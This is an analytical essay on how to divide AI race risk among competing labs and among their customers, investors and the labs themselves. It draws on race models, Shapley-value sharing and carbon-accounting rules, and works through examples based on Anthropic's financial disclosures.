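*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of race risk. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds AI first and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

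Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s × e*. But the team would have won anyway in 1 case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely, which costs *ε/n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

> se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)
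>
> probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, a single team causes no risk, two teams cause a 25% risk, three cause 50% and four cause 62.5%. All of this is race risk. If any one of the three teams dropped out, the risk would fall by 25 points. Assigning 25 points to each team would add up to 75, but there are only 50 to assign.

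The risk also depends on what the teams know. For two teams with the same *e* and *μ*, it rises from 25% to 50% if each learns its own capability, and to about 52% if everyone's capability is public. In the public case, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.9 means a 10% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.1 means 90%. Only the leader can cause the disaster, but its likelihood depends on how close the second team is. Someone who blames whoever builds the dangerous system would assign all the responsibility to the leader, even though the leader would have been safe without its rival.

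The number of labs also matters in later models, but these differ on how rivals respond to each other. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. As more firms enter, each one shifts resources towards speed, according to an account by UChicago Harris (2026). Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. If one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too, so a lab's effect on total risk can exceed the risk from its own models.

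Gan finds that rivals may also do the opposite. When one of three similar labs slows down a little, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each surviving lab would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan also finds that each extra lab adds less risk. One lab on its own would create 6%, two create 53%, three 75% and four 81%. (At a given pace, total hazard in this calculation is the same for any number of labs, so the increases come only from labs going faster.)

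*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for the pressure in these models. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on what their opponent did and on fear of falling behind, not just on their attitude to risk. But each participant's risk affected only that participant, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when their choices endanger everyone.

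None of this gives a reason to divide risk among labs by revenue. Revenue might matter if richer labs can go faster. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and that developer could be small.

### Averaging over every order

Gan faces a smaller version of the division problem when explaining why racing labs go so fast. One cause is the prize for arriving early, and the other is that each lab bears only part of the danger it adds. Removing the prize first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total drop to the common rule's 6%. Removing the other cause first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39% of the total drop. Gan reports both shares and their average, 65%.

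The Shapley value extends this averaging to any number of contributors. It gives each contributor the average of what it adds over every order in which the contributors could join. It began as a rule for sharing a surplus that several producers had created together, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, and researchers have since used it to divide blame. As a formula:

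> lab's share = sum over every group S of other labs of [s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × (risk with S and the lab − risk with S alone)

Here *n* is the number of labs and *s* is the number in group S. The factor in square brackets is the fraction of orderings of the labs in which exactly the labs in S come before the lab in question.

To apply this to Labs A, B and C, we need to specify how much race risk each combination of labs would create. Suppose that C, the smallest lab, is also the most reckless. Suppose also that any lab alone creates no race risk, A and B together create 0.4 percentage points, A and C create 0.8, B and C create 0.6, and all three create the full 1.0. The next table shows what each lab adds in each order.

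| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B, A, C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, C, A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.433 |

The averages sum to exactly one percentage point. Replacing the revenue shares with them changes what the insurer's $10 million carries at each lab.

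| Lab | Share of revenue | Share of race risk | Insurer's allotment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33.3% | 0.67 in a million |
| B | 30% | 23.3% | 0.78 in a million |
| C | 20% | 43.3% | 2.17 in a million |

The original formula gave one in a million whichever lab the insurer paid. With the revised formula, $10 million spent at C carries 3.25 times the risk of $10 million spent at A, because C has 1.3 times A's risk and 0.4 times its revenue. The insurer can now use the results to compare labs, but they are average risks per dollar and don't measure how the risk would change if it moved its contract.

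A simpler method assigns each lab the amount by which risk would fall if it left the race. This gives 0.4 percentage points for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. A regulator deciding which lab to close would need these numbers, but as shares they add up to 1.2 points, more than the total race risk of 1.0. The sum can also be less than the total. In Gan's model, removing any one of three labs lowers the risk by 22 points, for a sum of 66, while the three labs' race risk is 69.

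Averaging over every order, including those that never happened, keeps a lab's share from depending on when it started. If A started first, followed by B and then C, the first row of the table matches what happened, but it gives A 0 only because A was there before anyone else. A could have slowed down once B arrived, and the risk from A and B together requires both of them. Whether joining a race is worse than being caught up in one is a question about blame, which belongs in a separate argument.

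*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide risk above a safe baseline and lists four properties of the rule. The shares sum to the total, and contributors with equal effects get equal shares. A contributor that never changes the risk has a share of zero, so adding an empty shell company to the list would not change any lab's share. Finally, when risks are added together, each contributor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the separate risks. This helps when experts disagree, because a buyer can average their risk estimates for each combination of labs and get the same shares as by calculating them for each expert and then averaging.

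The rule's results still depend on how companies are listed. Suppose C splits into a company that trains models and a company that runs them, each useless without the other. The danger is unchanged, but the two halves of C now get 0.533 between them, while A falls to 0.267 and B to 0.2. Anyone using the method would therefore need to count companies under common control as one.

Adding real participants changes the shares too. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) warns that its Shapley-based measure compares players only within a single game, so a third of the risk in a race among three American labs isn't comparable with a third in a race that includes Chinese labs. Governments arguably belong in the division as well. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose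 AI and to governance actors such as regulators, although responsibility for addressing a risk is different from having added to it.

### Who could supply the numbers

Besides the zeros, the method needs four estimates for three labs, 57 for six, and 1,013 for ten. Every estimate except the one that includes all the labs is for a hypothetical race.

Models can produce all of these figures at once, but they usually treat the labs as identical. Gan's main calculations use three identical labs, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, though it notes that the real race may have more. If labs are identical, the Shapley value divides the risk equally. Calculating unequal shares requires facts about each lab, such as how much computing power it uses for safety, how long it tests an AI model before release, and whether it speeds up after a rival's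 announcement.

The labs hold most of this information and have an obvious interest in presenting it favourably, so outside auditors could help. California has passed laws to set up independent organisations that assess whether AI systems comply with state law and to create a register of AI auditors, according to the L.A. Times. Six AI and chip companies also accepted safety audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, though Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop. Audits like these might show that C is careless, but not how much C's presence makes A hurry.

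A panel of forecasters is probably the best available source for this. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its experts for probabilities under different scenarios, and it could ask how the risk would change if a particular lab left the race. The answers would be rough. Forecasters don't agree on the total risk, so they would be unlikely to agree on 57 variations of it.

A buyer can compare labs without knowing the total risk. If every figure in the three-lab example were ten times higher or lower, A, B and C would keep the same percentages, and a dollar at C would still carry 3.25 times as much risk as a dollar at A. C could look worse than A even if its share of the risk had been greatly overestimated, because it has less revenue to spread that risk over. If the two labs had equal shares, a dollar at C would carry 2.5 times as much risk, and C would look better than A only if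 its share were less than 40% of A's. A small lab can therefore look bad on this measure without being reckless, and it would look better if it sold more, even if it changed nothing about how it builds its models.

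## Dividing one total among customers, investors and the lab

The spending formula assigns all of Lab A's half a percentage point of risk to its customers, although its investors and the lab itself have as much reason to accept responsibility for all of it. The lab would have no business without customers, but investors own it, and its managers decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. If customers, investors and the lab each accepted full responsibility, their shares would add up to 300% of Lab A's risk, or one and a half percentage points, which is more than the race risk from all three labs together.

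### Why carbon inventories overlap

Carbon accountants accept overlap like this. In an example from GHG Protocol, a power generator's emissions are scope 1 for the generator, scope 2 for the company that uses the power to run an appliance, and scope 3 for both the appliance's manufacturer and the shop that sold it. One tonne from the power station therefore appears in four inventories, and adding them together would count it four times.

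The GHG Protocol defends this on the grounds that each company can cut the same tonne of emissions in a different way. The manufacturer can make the appliance more efficient, the shop can stock better ones, and the user can run it less. The same defence works for the AI race if the aim is to identify who could reduce the risk. Lab A can test for longer, the insurer can make testing a condition of its contract, and a shareholder can vote.

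The defence no longer holds once money is at stake. If a reduction earns credit or has a price, the GHG Protocol tells companies to settle by contract who owns it, so that two companies don't sell the same tonne. The insurer's case is closer to this one, because a company that wants to pay for its share of a risk needs to know that nobody else is paying for the same share.

### Dividing by ownership

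Investors have their own rule for dividing a company's emissions, and it does add up. Dutch financial institutions founded the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF) in 2015, and by November 2025 it had more than 670 members. The third edition of its rules, PCAF's *The Global GHG Accounting and Reporting Standard Part A* (2025), covers ten kinds of loans and investments. For shares and ordinary business loans, the investor multiplies the company's emissions by an attribution factor:

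> attribution factor = amount outstanding ÷ (value of the company's equity + its debt)

For a listed company, equity means the market value of the shares. Suppose Lab A's shares are worth $450 billion and it owes $50 billion. A pension fund with $5 billion of the shares has a factor of 1%, and so does a bank that has lent Lab A $5 billion. The factors of all shareholders add up to 90%, and those of all lenders to 10%.

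The current Scope 3 standard instead divides a company's emissions among shareholders by their share of the equity alone. The pension fund would report 1.11% of the emissions and all the shareholders together would report 100%, so anything that lenders reported would bring the total above 100%. GHG Protocol's draft revision C10 would include debt in the calculation, as PCAF does.

Another draft revision, C6, would add a different kind of overlap by requiring investors to count the scope 3 emissions of the companies they invest in. A fund with shares in both Lab A and the insurer would count some of Lab A's emissions once as part-owner of the lab and again through the insurer's purchases.

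Even with debt included, an investor's portion can depend on whether convertible notes count as debt or as shares. Amazon holds about $6.2 billion of notes from Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, and can convert them into 1.84 billion shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). The notes equal about 0.4% of that valuation at face value, but about 10%, or $153 billion, if converted into shares.

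Ownership also doesn't reliably show who makes the decisions. Under Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven co-founders gets a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust can elect most of the board through another special class. Neither class has any economic rights, so an ownership rule would assign its holder no responsibility, while ordinary non-voting shares, which belong mainly to business partners, would count in full. If making the decisions brings responsibility, the lab's decision-makers need a separate part of the total.

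PCAF's rule also leaves no share for customers. This isn't a flaw in carbon accounting, where investors' figures can overlap with everyone else's. But if investors' 100% were the whole total, the insurer's share would be zero.

### Putting revenue and capital in one pool

A simple way to include both customers and investors is to divide each one's money by the lab's revenue plus its new capital. If Lab A has $50 billion in revenue and raises $50 billion of new capital in the same year, the insurer's $10 million is 0.01% of the total rather than 0.02% of revenue, so its allotment halves to 0.5 in a million.

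The effect would be larger at Anthropic. The company reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's $17 billion, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion. Anthropic also raised $65 billion from private investors (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*) and expected about $79.4 billion from its public offering (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), which would bring the amount raised to at least $144 billion. A customer who paid it $10 million would account for 0.02% of the revenue but 0.005% of the pool.

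The pool treats a dollar of revenue and a dollar of capital as equal, but a lab has to spend some of its revenue on serving the customer who paid it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that, after the costs of running its models for customers, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had 66 cents left from each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 2 cents in the first half of 2025. An investor's $10 million involves none of these costs, while $10 million from a customer would have left Anthropic with only $200,000 for research and everything else in the first half of 2025, and $6.6 million a year later.

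Labs also don't spend capital as soon as they raise it. By the end of September, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The pool would assign this year's investors most of this year's risk for money that is largely unspent. Their money still matters, because a large reserve makes it easier for a lab to sign long contracts for computing power, and Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of contracts and leases. But it seems wrong to count unspent money as if it had already paid for a year of racing.

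Pooling can also count the same spending twice. Suppose Lab A borrows $50 billion, spends it on training, and repays the loan from the next year's revenue. It has spent $50 billion on training, but $100 billion has entered the pool over the two years.

It would make more sense to divide the risk according to who paid for the lab's spending in a given year. Customers pay through revenue, and investors cover any shortfall. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*), so customers covered 36% of its operating expenses. In the first nine months of 2026 they covered 96%. These percentages are approximate because operating expenses include some non-cash charges. If Lab A spent $60 billion in a year when its revenue was $50 billion, customers would take five sixths of the risk and the insurer's allotment would be 0.83 in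 a million.

Some investors also get their money back as suppliers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. If the division counted only net payments, Amazon's contribution could be negative even though it finances the lab, supplies its computers and sells its models. Each role would need its own share of the total, but neither the spending formula nor PCAF's rule assigns one to suppliers.

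### Sharing along the supply chain

Under Lenzen and colleagues' system of shared producer and consumer responsibility, each firm keeps a fraction of the burden that it creates or inherits from its suppliers, and passes the rest to its customers in proportion to what they buy:

> fraction a firm keeps = value added ÷ net output

A firm's value added is the value of its output minus what it buys from other firms. Its net output leaves out sales within its own industry. If Lab A has sales of $50 billion and buys $30 billion of computing and other inputs, its value added is $20 billion, or 40% of sales. It keeps 40% of its half percentage point and passes 60% to customers. The insurer's share of that 60% is 0.6 in a million.

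The insurer is also a firm, so it passes on part of its share. If value added is half of its sales, it keeps 0.3 in a million and passes the other 0.3 on to its policyholders. The original formula stops at the lab's customers, although most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which have customers of their own.

Letting every firm keep half the risk would be simpler, but labs could change the result by reorganising. If Lab A split into a company that trains models and a company that runs them, the first would keep 50% and the second 25%, so customers would receive 25% instead of 50%. Basing the shares on value added avoids this. Suppose the training company buys $30 billion of inputs and sells its models for $40 billion to the other company, which sells access for $50 billion. The training company keeps a quarter of the risk, and the other company keeps a fifth of the remaining three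 quarters, or 15%. Together they keep 40%, the same as before the split.

This works so neatly only if the second company buys nothing else. If $10 billion of the computing moved to the company that runs the models, and the training company charged it $30 billion instead of $40 billion, the two companies would together keep about 47% of any risk that began in training. Using value added makes it harder, but not impossible, to change the result by reorganising.

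A more basic criticism is that value added may not measure responsibility. A reckless lab with thin margins would pass a larger share of its risk to customers than a careful lab with high margins would. The usual defence is that firms with high value added tend to have more control over what they make and how, but value added is still an odd proxy for how carefully a lab tests its models.

The formula can also produce impossible shares when a lab loses money. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on computing. If all that computing counts as a current purchase, its value added was negative, so the formula would have assigned it a negative share of the risk and its customers more than 100%. National statisticians treat research and development as investment, and treating training the same way would reduce this problem. It would also increase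 the lab's share, so the customers' share depends partly on how training is classified.

Gallego and Lenzen's version, which includes workers and investors, would divide Lab A's 40% again. If $8 billion of the lab's value added went to wages and $12 billion to investors, workers would take 16% of the lab's risk and investors 24%. The lab would have no share left unless some of the 40% were reserved for the people in charge.

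### Passing a liability to the buyer

Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna proposed a different system, E-liability, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2021. Each company keeps a ledger of emissions that works like its accounts for stock:

> closing balance = opening balance + own emissions + emissions bought from suppliers − emissions passed to customers

Suppose a steelworks emits 80 tonnes and buys ore that carries 20 tonnes of emissions. When it sells the steel to a carmaker, 100 tonnes leave its ledger and enter the carmaker's. Each tonne is on only one ledger at a time, so nobody counts it twice, and it moves along the chain until it reaches the final buyer.

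For Lab A, this comes close to the original spending formula. The lab passes its half point to customers along with its products, investors get nothing, and the insurer's allotment is one in a million if the lab divides the risk by price. But Lab A could keep the risk of a model it has trained but not yet released until somebody buys access to it. This year's customers would then no longer carry the risk of next year's model, and the lab would keep the risk of any model it never sold.

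Critics object that a company can pass all its liability to its customers by selling its products. Supporters can reply that buyers see how much liability comes with each product and can choose a supplier with less. This is a good reply for steel, where buyers can compare emissions per kilogram, but it is weaker for an AI lab, because customers can compare liabilities only if someone has estimated the risk from each lab.

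The system also leaves out what happens after a sale. A carmaker doesn't count the petrol that its cars burn, which gives it less reason to make them efficient. The reply is that drivers already count the petrol, so the carmaker would be counting it twice. By the same logic, if a criminal used Lab A's model to attack a hospital, the attack would count only against the criminal, even if Lab A had skipped the tests that would have prevented it.

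The ledgers also work only if nearly every supplier takes part. Companies can use estimates for those that don't, and auditors already check transfers like these in ordinary accounts. But Lab A's first entry would be an estimate of its share of race risk, and careful bookkeeping after that wouldn't make that estimate more accurate.

All the rules in the next table divide Lab A's risk without overlap, but they give the insurer very different allotments.

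| Rule | Lab | Investors | Customers | Insurer's allotment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-liability, with all the risk passed on | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 in a million |
| Who paid for the year's $60 billion of spending | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0.83 in a million |
| Value added, before the insurer passes any on | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.6 in a million |
| Revenue and new capital in one pool | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 in a million |
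| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 in a million |
| PCAF's rule alone | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Most of these rules assign no responsibility to the lab, which is hard to accept when the lab decides how fast to go. It would be more reasonable to set the lab's share first and then divide the rest according to who paid for the year's spending. If the lab kept half, the insurer would carry about 0.42 in a million. But no accounting rule can determine that the lab's share should be half, because that is a moral judgment about how to weigh decisions against money.

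### When the money passes through a reseller

Many buyers never pay a lab directly. Suppose the insurer pays a software vendor $10 million for a claims-handling program, and the vendor pays Lab A $4 million for the model inside it. Only the $4 million counts, because the rest is not part of Lab A's revenue. It is 0.008% of that revenue, which corresponds to a risk of 0.4 in a million if customers carry all the risk.

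Counting the full $10 million would make the shares add up to more than 100%. If all of Lab A's $50 billion came through vendors like this one, their clients would have paid $125 billion, and the clients' shares would total 250%. The buyer's payment and the lab's revenue therefore have to be measured at the same point in the chain.

Under Scope 3, both the vendor and the insurer would count the emissions behind the $4 million. E-liability would pass all 0.4 in a million to the insurer. Under shared responsibility, Lab A keeps 40% and passes 0.24 to the vendor. If the vendor buys nothing else, $6 million of its $10 million is value added, so it keeps 60% of the 0.24 (0.144) and passes the remaining 0.096 to the insurer.

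It probably makes more sense to assign the 0.4 by who chose the lab than by value added, because the vendor's margin could be the same whoever chose. If the insurer asked for Lab A's model by name, the vendor does little more than pass the insurer's money to the lab. If the vendor chose the model and could replace it without telling anyone, the 0.4 is better assigned to the vendor than to a client who may not know which lab it is paying.

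Cloud companies are a different kind of reseller. They bill customers for Claude, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, as Hindustan Times describes, and this business made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Before the prospectus came out, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* expected scrutiny of whether Anthropic or the cloud company counts as the seller in these deals. Anthropic's revenue includes the cloud company's fee only if Anthropic is the seller.

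Anthropic lists the fees it pays to cloud companies and other partners among its costs, which implies that its revenue includes them. An insurer that pays a cloud company $10 million for Claude should therefore count all $10 million. These fees rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so they totaled at least that much in the later period. If Anthropic had excluded them, its revenue for that half-year would have been at most $13.6 billion instead of $16.3 billion, and every direct customer's spending share would have been at least about a fifth larger. Two labs with identical sales could report different revenues if only one included such fees, so a buyer would have to put both labs' revenues on the same basis before comparing its shares.

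The insurer's invoice from its vendor won't show the $4 million, and a vendor that buys from several labs may not track which client used which model. The labs' own disclosures help only a little. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers made up about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but Anthropic didn't name them. If some of the five are resellers, part of their share may belong to thousands of clients that Anthropic has never billed.

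## Whether a dollar of revenue measures a buyer's contribution

All the rules for sharing Lab A's risk start with a total and divide it. None of them reveals how much lower the total would have been if the insurer had kept its $10 million. The two quantities can differ even in a very simple model, in which race risk *T* depends only on the labs' combined revenue *S*. A buyer that spends *x* gets an allotment based on the average risk per dollar:

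> allotment = x × T(S) ÷ S

If *x* is small compared with *S*, the purchase itself adds about:

> effect = x × T′(S)

Here *T′(S)* is the marginal risk per dollar, the slope of the risk curve at the present level of spending.

Average risk, *T(S)/S*, equals marginal risk, *T′(S)*, at every level of spending only if total risk is a straight line through zero. Setting the two equal gives *T′/T = 1/S*, which integrates to *ln T = ln S + constant*, so *T = kS*. Other curves may have the same average and slope at one level of spending, but not at all of them.

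### How far apart the two can be

In the three-lab market, revenue is $100 billion and race risk is one percentage point. The insurer's allotment is 0.0001 points, or one in a million. The insurer's actual effect on risk depends on the shape of the curve relating revenue to risk.

| How risk grows with spending | Insurer's allotment | Insurer's effect | All customers' effects added up |
|---|---|---|---|
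| As the square root | 0.0001 points | 0.00005 points | 0.5 points |
| In proportion | 0.0001 points | 0.0001 points | 1 point |
| As the square | 0.0001 points | 0.0002 points | 2 points |
| Half the risk exists without revenue, the rest grows in proportion | 0.0001 points | 0.00005 points | 0.5 points |

The last row describes a straight line that doesn't pass through zero. It would apply if investors would finance a somewhat slower race even with no customers.

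To convert an allotment into an effect, a buyer needs only the elasticity of risk, which is the percentage by which risk rises when spending rises by 1%. The elasticity is 0.5 in the first and last rows, 1 in the second and 2 in the third.

Risk might grow with the square root of revenue if the easiest research comes first and each extra billion dollars buys a smaller advance. It might grow with the square of revenue if revenue both speeds up the labs and attracts new rivals. That curve can't steepen forever, because a probability can't exceed 100%, so the marginal risk of a dollar might be above the average risk per dollar while the industry is small and below it later.

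As with the labs, the buyers' marginal effects can't serve as their shares of responsibility, because these effects add up to the total risk only if all the risk grows in proportion to spending.

### When the spending share is a fair division

A spending share can be a fair way to divide the risk even if it is a poor guide to what one buyer changes. The Shapley value, which divided risk among labs in the three-lab example, can also divide it among dollars. The version for very many tiny contributors is called Aumann-Shapley cost sharing.

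Imagine that the $100 billion arrives one dollar at a time in random order. When a fraction *t* has arrived, spending is *tS* and the next dollar adds *T′(tS)*. Any given dollar is equally likely to arrive at any point, so its share is the average over all of them:

> share per dollar = ∫₀¹ T′(tS) dt = [T(S) − T(0)] ÷ S

If there is no race risk without revenue, *T(0)* is zero and the result is *T(S)/S*. The insurer's share of the risk then equals its share of the spending, whatever the shape of the curve. If risk grows as the square of revenue, for example, the insurer's $10 million adds almost nothing if it arrives first, 0.0001 points if it arrives halfway and 0.0002 points if it arrives last, for an average of 0.0001 points.

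This argument does support the spending formula, but it depends mostly on the assumption that all dollars contribute equally. Given that assumption, any rule that gives equal shares to equal contributions, and whose shares add up to the total, must assign the same amount to each dollar. The formula also assigns customers too much responsibility if some risk would exist without them. In the last row of the table, customers have only half a point to divide, and the insurer's share is 0.00005.

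If some dollars of revenue add more to risk than others, the random-order calculation no longer gives each buyer its share of spending. Suppose risk depends on the money labs have left after serving their customers. Responsibility should then be allocated by the margin on each buyer's purchases. If half of the $100 billion in revenue comes from sales that leave 80 cents per dollar and half from sales that leave 20 cents, the labs have $50 billion left. A buyer that spends $10 million on the high-margin product contributes $8 million of this and gets 1.6 in a million, while a buyer that spends the same on the low-margin product gets 0.4 in a million.

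The risk that one dollar adds can also depend on other dollars. Suppose labs need both revenue and capital to race, so that risk is proportional to the product of the two, and they have $80 billion of revenue and $20 billion of capital. When dollars are added in a random order, both kinds build up together, and the calculation assigns half the risk to each kind, whatever the amounts. An investor's dollar then carries four times as much risk as a customer's.

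Some customers contribute to the race in ways besides spending. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other labs that trained their models on Claude's answers. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of the year. A rival that pays $10 million to train its models on Claude's answers helps fund Anthropic and also narrows Anthropic's lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrower lead makes the leading team less careful when everyone can see the lead. An insurer that spends $10 million using Claude to draft letters accounts for the same share of spending but doesn't help a rival catch up.

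### Where a dollar goes

The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show how much a dollar of revenue can differ between labs. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. The next table compares them with Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, from Tom's Hardware's analysis of Anthropic's prospectus.

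| For each dollar of revenue | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 15 cents | 57 cents |
| Partner fees, sales and marketing | 19 cents | 44 cents |
| Left for everything else | 66 cents | −1 cent |
| Spent on R&D | at least 36 cents, on computing alone | $1.47 |

OpenAI's customers paid for roughly what it cost to serve them and to find more of them, and investors paid for the research. Someone who counts only cash could conclude that a customer's $10 million added nothing to OpenAI's research that year. (OpenAI's margin also depends on who calculates it. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives an adjusted gross margin of 33% for 2025, while the audited figures imply 43%.)

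These figures are also averages, and the amount left over from an additional dollar of revenue can differ. Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and the amount it has doesn't vary with demand in the meantime. While some of that capacity is idle, a new customer costs almost nothing to serve, so nearly the whole dollar is left over. Once it is all in use, Anthropic has to buy short-term capacity at a higher price.

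This seems to have happened in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company attributed much of the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Some of that computing may have gone to research, so the new customers weren't necessarily unprofitable. But the 66 cents from the first half of the year is a poor guide to what an extra dollar of revenue left in the third quarter.

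A payment also gives investors evidence of demand. In October 2026, while trying to raise money before Anthropic's public offering, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion after the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Even a customer whose payment only covers the cost of serving them adds to that figure.

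Equal amounts of spending can add unequally to this evidence. Financial Express reports that around 250 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over 12 months, a count that Anthropic gives to investors. The insurer adds one to that count when its spending over the period reaches $10 million, and any further spending leaves the count unchanged.

### Customers who pay too little, or nothing

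Some customers cost a lab more than they pay. The research firm SemiAnalysis used up the weekly limits on several flat-rate plans and priced that usage at the labs' standard developer rates. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports that a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan allowed up to $14,000 of usage, and a $200 Claude plan about $8,000.

Those amounts are prices, and the labs' costs are lower. SemiAnalysis also estimated that OpenAI breaks even on its $200 plan when a subscriber uses 5.7% of the allowance, and that Anthropic does so at roughly 10%. If costs rise in proportion to use, full use costs OpenAI about $3,500 a month and Anthropic about $2,000. Two ChatGPT subscribers on the plan would then have the same spending share even if one used 1% of the allowance, leaving OpenAI with $165 a month, and the other used all of it, costing OpenAI $3,300 a month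 more than the subscription brings in.

The heavy user probably doesn't make the race safer by costing OpenAI money. Heavy use might persuade investors that people want the product, or lead the lab to order more computing. These effects depend on how much the person uses the model, which the $200 doesn't measure.

The formula assigns no responsibility to free users, who make up about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost Anthropic up to $640 million in the first half of 2026. A lab presumably accepts this cost because it expects some free users to pay later, or because a large audience helps in other ways. If the lab is right, a free user can contribute more to its growth than a subscriber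 who never opens the app.

### When one customer displaces another

During a computing shortage, a new customer may add no revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand, and paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Anthropic's prospectus describes a business where "customer demand exceeds available compute".

Suppose Lab A has no spare capacity when the insurer signs its $10 million contract. Another customer paying the same price has to go without, so Lab A's revenue is unchanged. That customer may buy from Lab B instead, in which case the insurer's contract raises Lab B's revenue. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reports that frequent outages were pushing some of Anthropic's business clients to competitors.

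Lab A might also raise its prices, so that the insurer's demand would bring in extra money after all. Or it could serve the insurer with computers that its researchers would otherwise have used, which would slow research for a while. Anthropic treats its computing as one shared resource for research and customers, so it could do this. Over a year or two, a queue of customers gives Lab A a reason to order more capacity. The insurer's effect could therefore be close to zero or even negative this quarter, and positive later.

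Carbon accountants have the same problem with recycled materials. Kumar Venkat, who runs a climate data company, explains that when a firm buys more of a limited supply of recycled material, other buyers get less and use new material instead. The firm's reported emissions fall, but the other buyers' emissions rise, and the total stays the same in the short term. Venkat adds that many buyers acting together could change what suppliers produce later.

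The average risk per dollar makes the most sense for a group that includes everyone. If all the customers stopped paying and race risk fell to zero, the reduction per dollar would be *T(S)/S*. The insurer's allotment is thus its proportional share of what all the customers could change together, whether or not the insurer could change anything alone.

### Would the labs raise the money anyway?

Many people who pay for AI models doubt that their money makes a difference, because a well-funded lab could raise the same money by selling shares. A customer's payment would then only reduce how many shares the lab has to sell. The existing owners would keep a little more of the company, and the lab would race just as fast.

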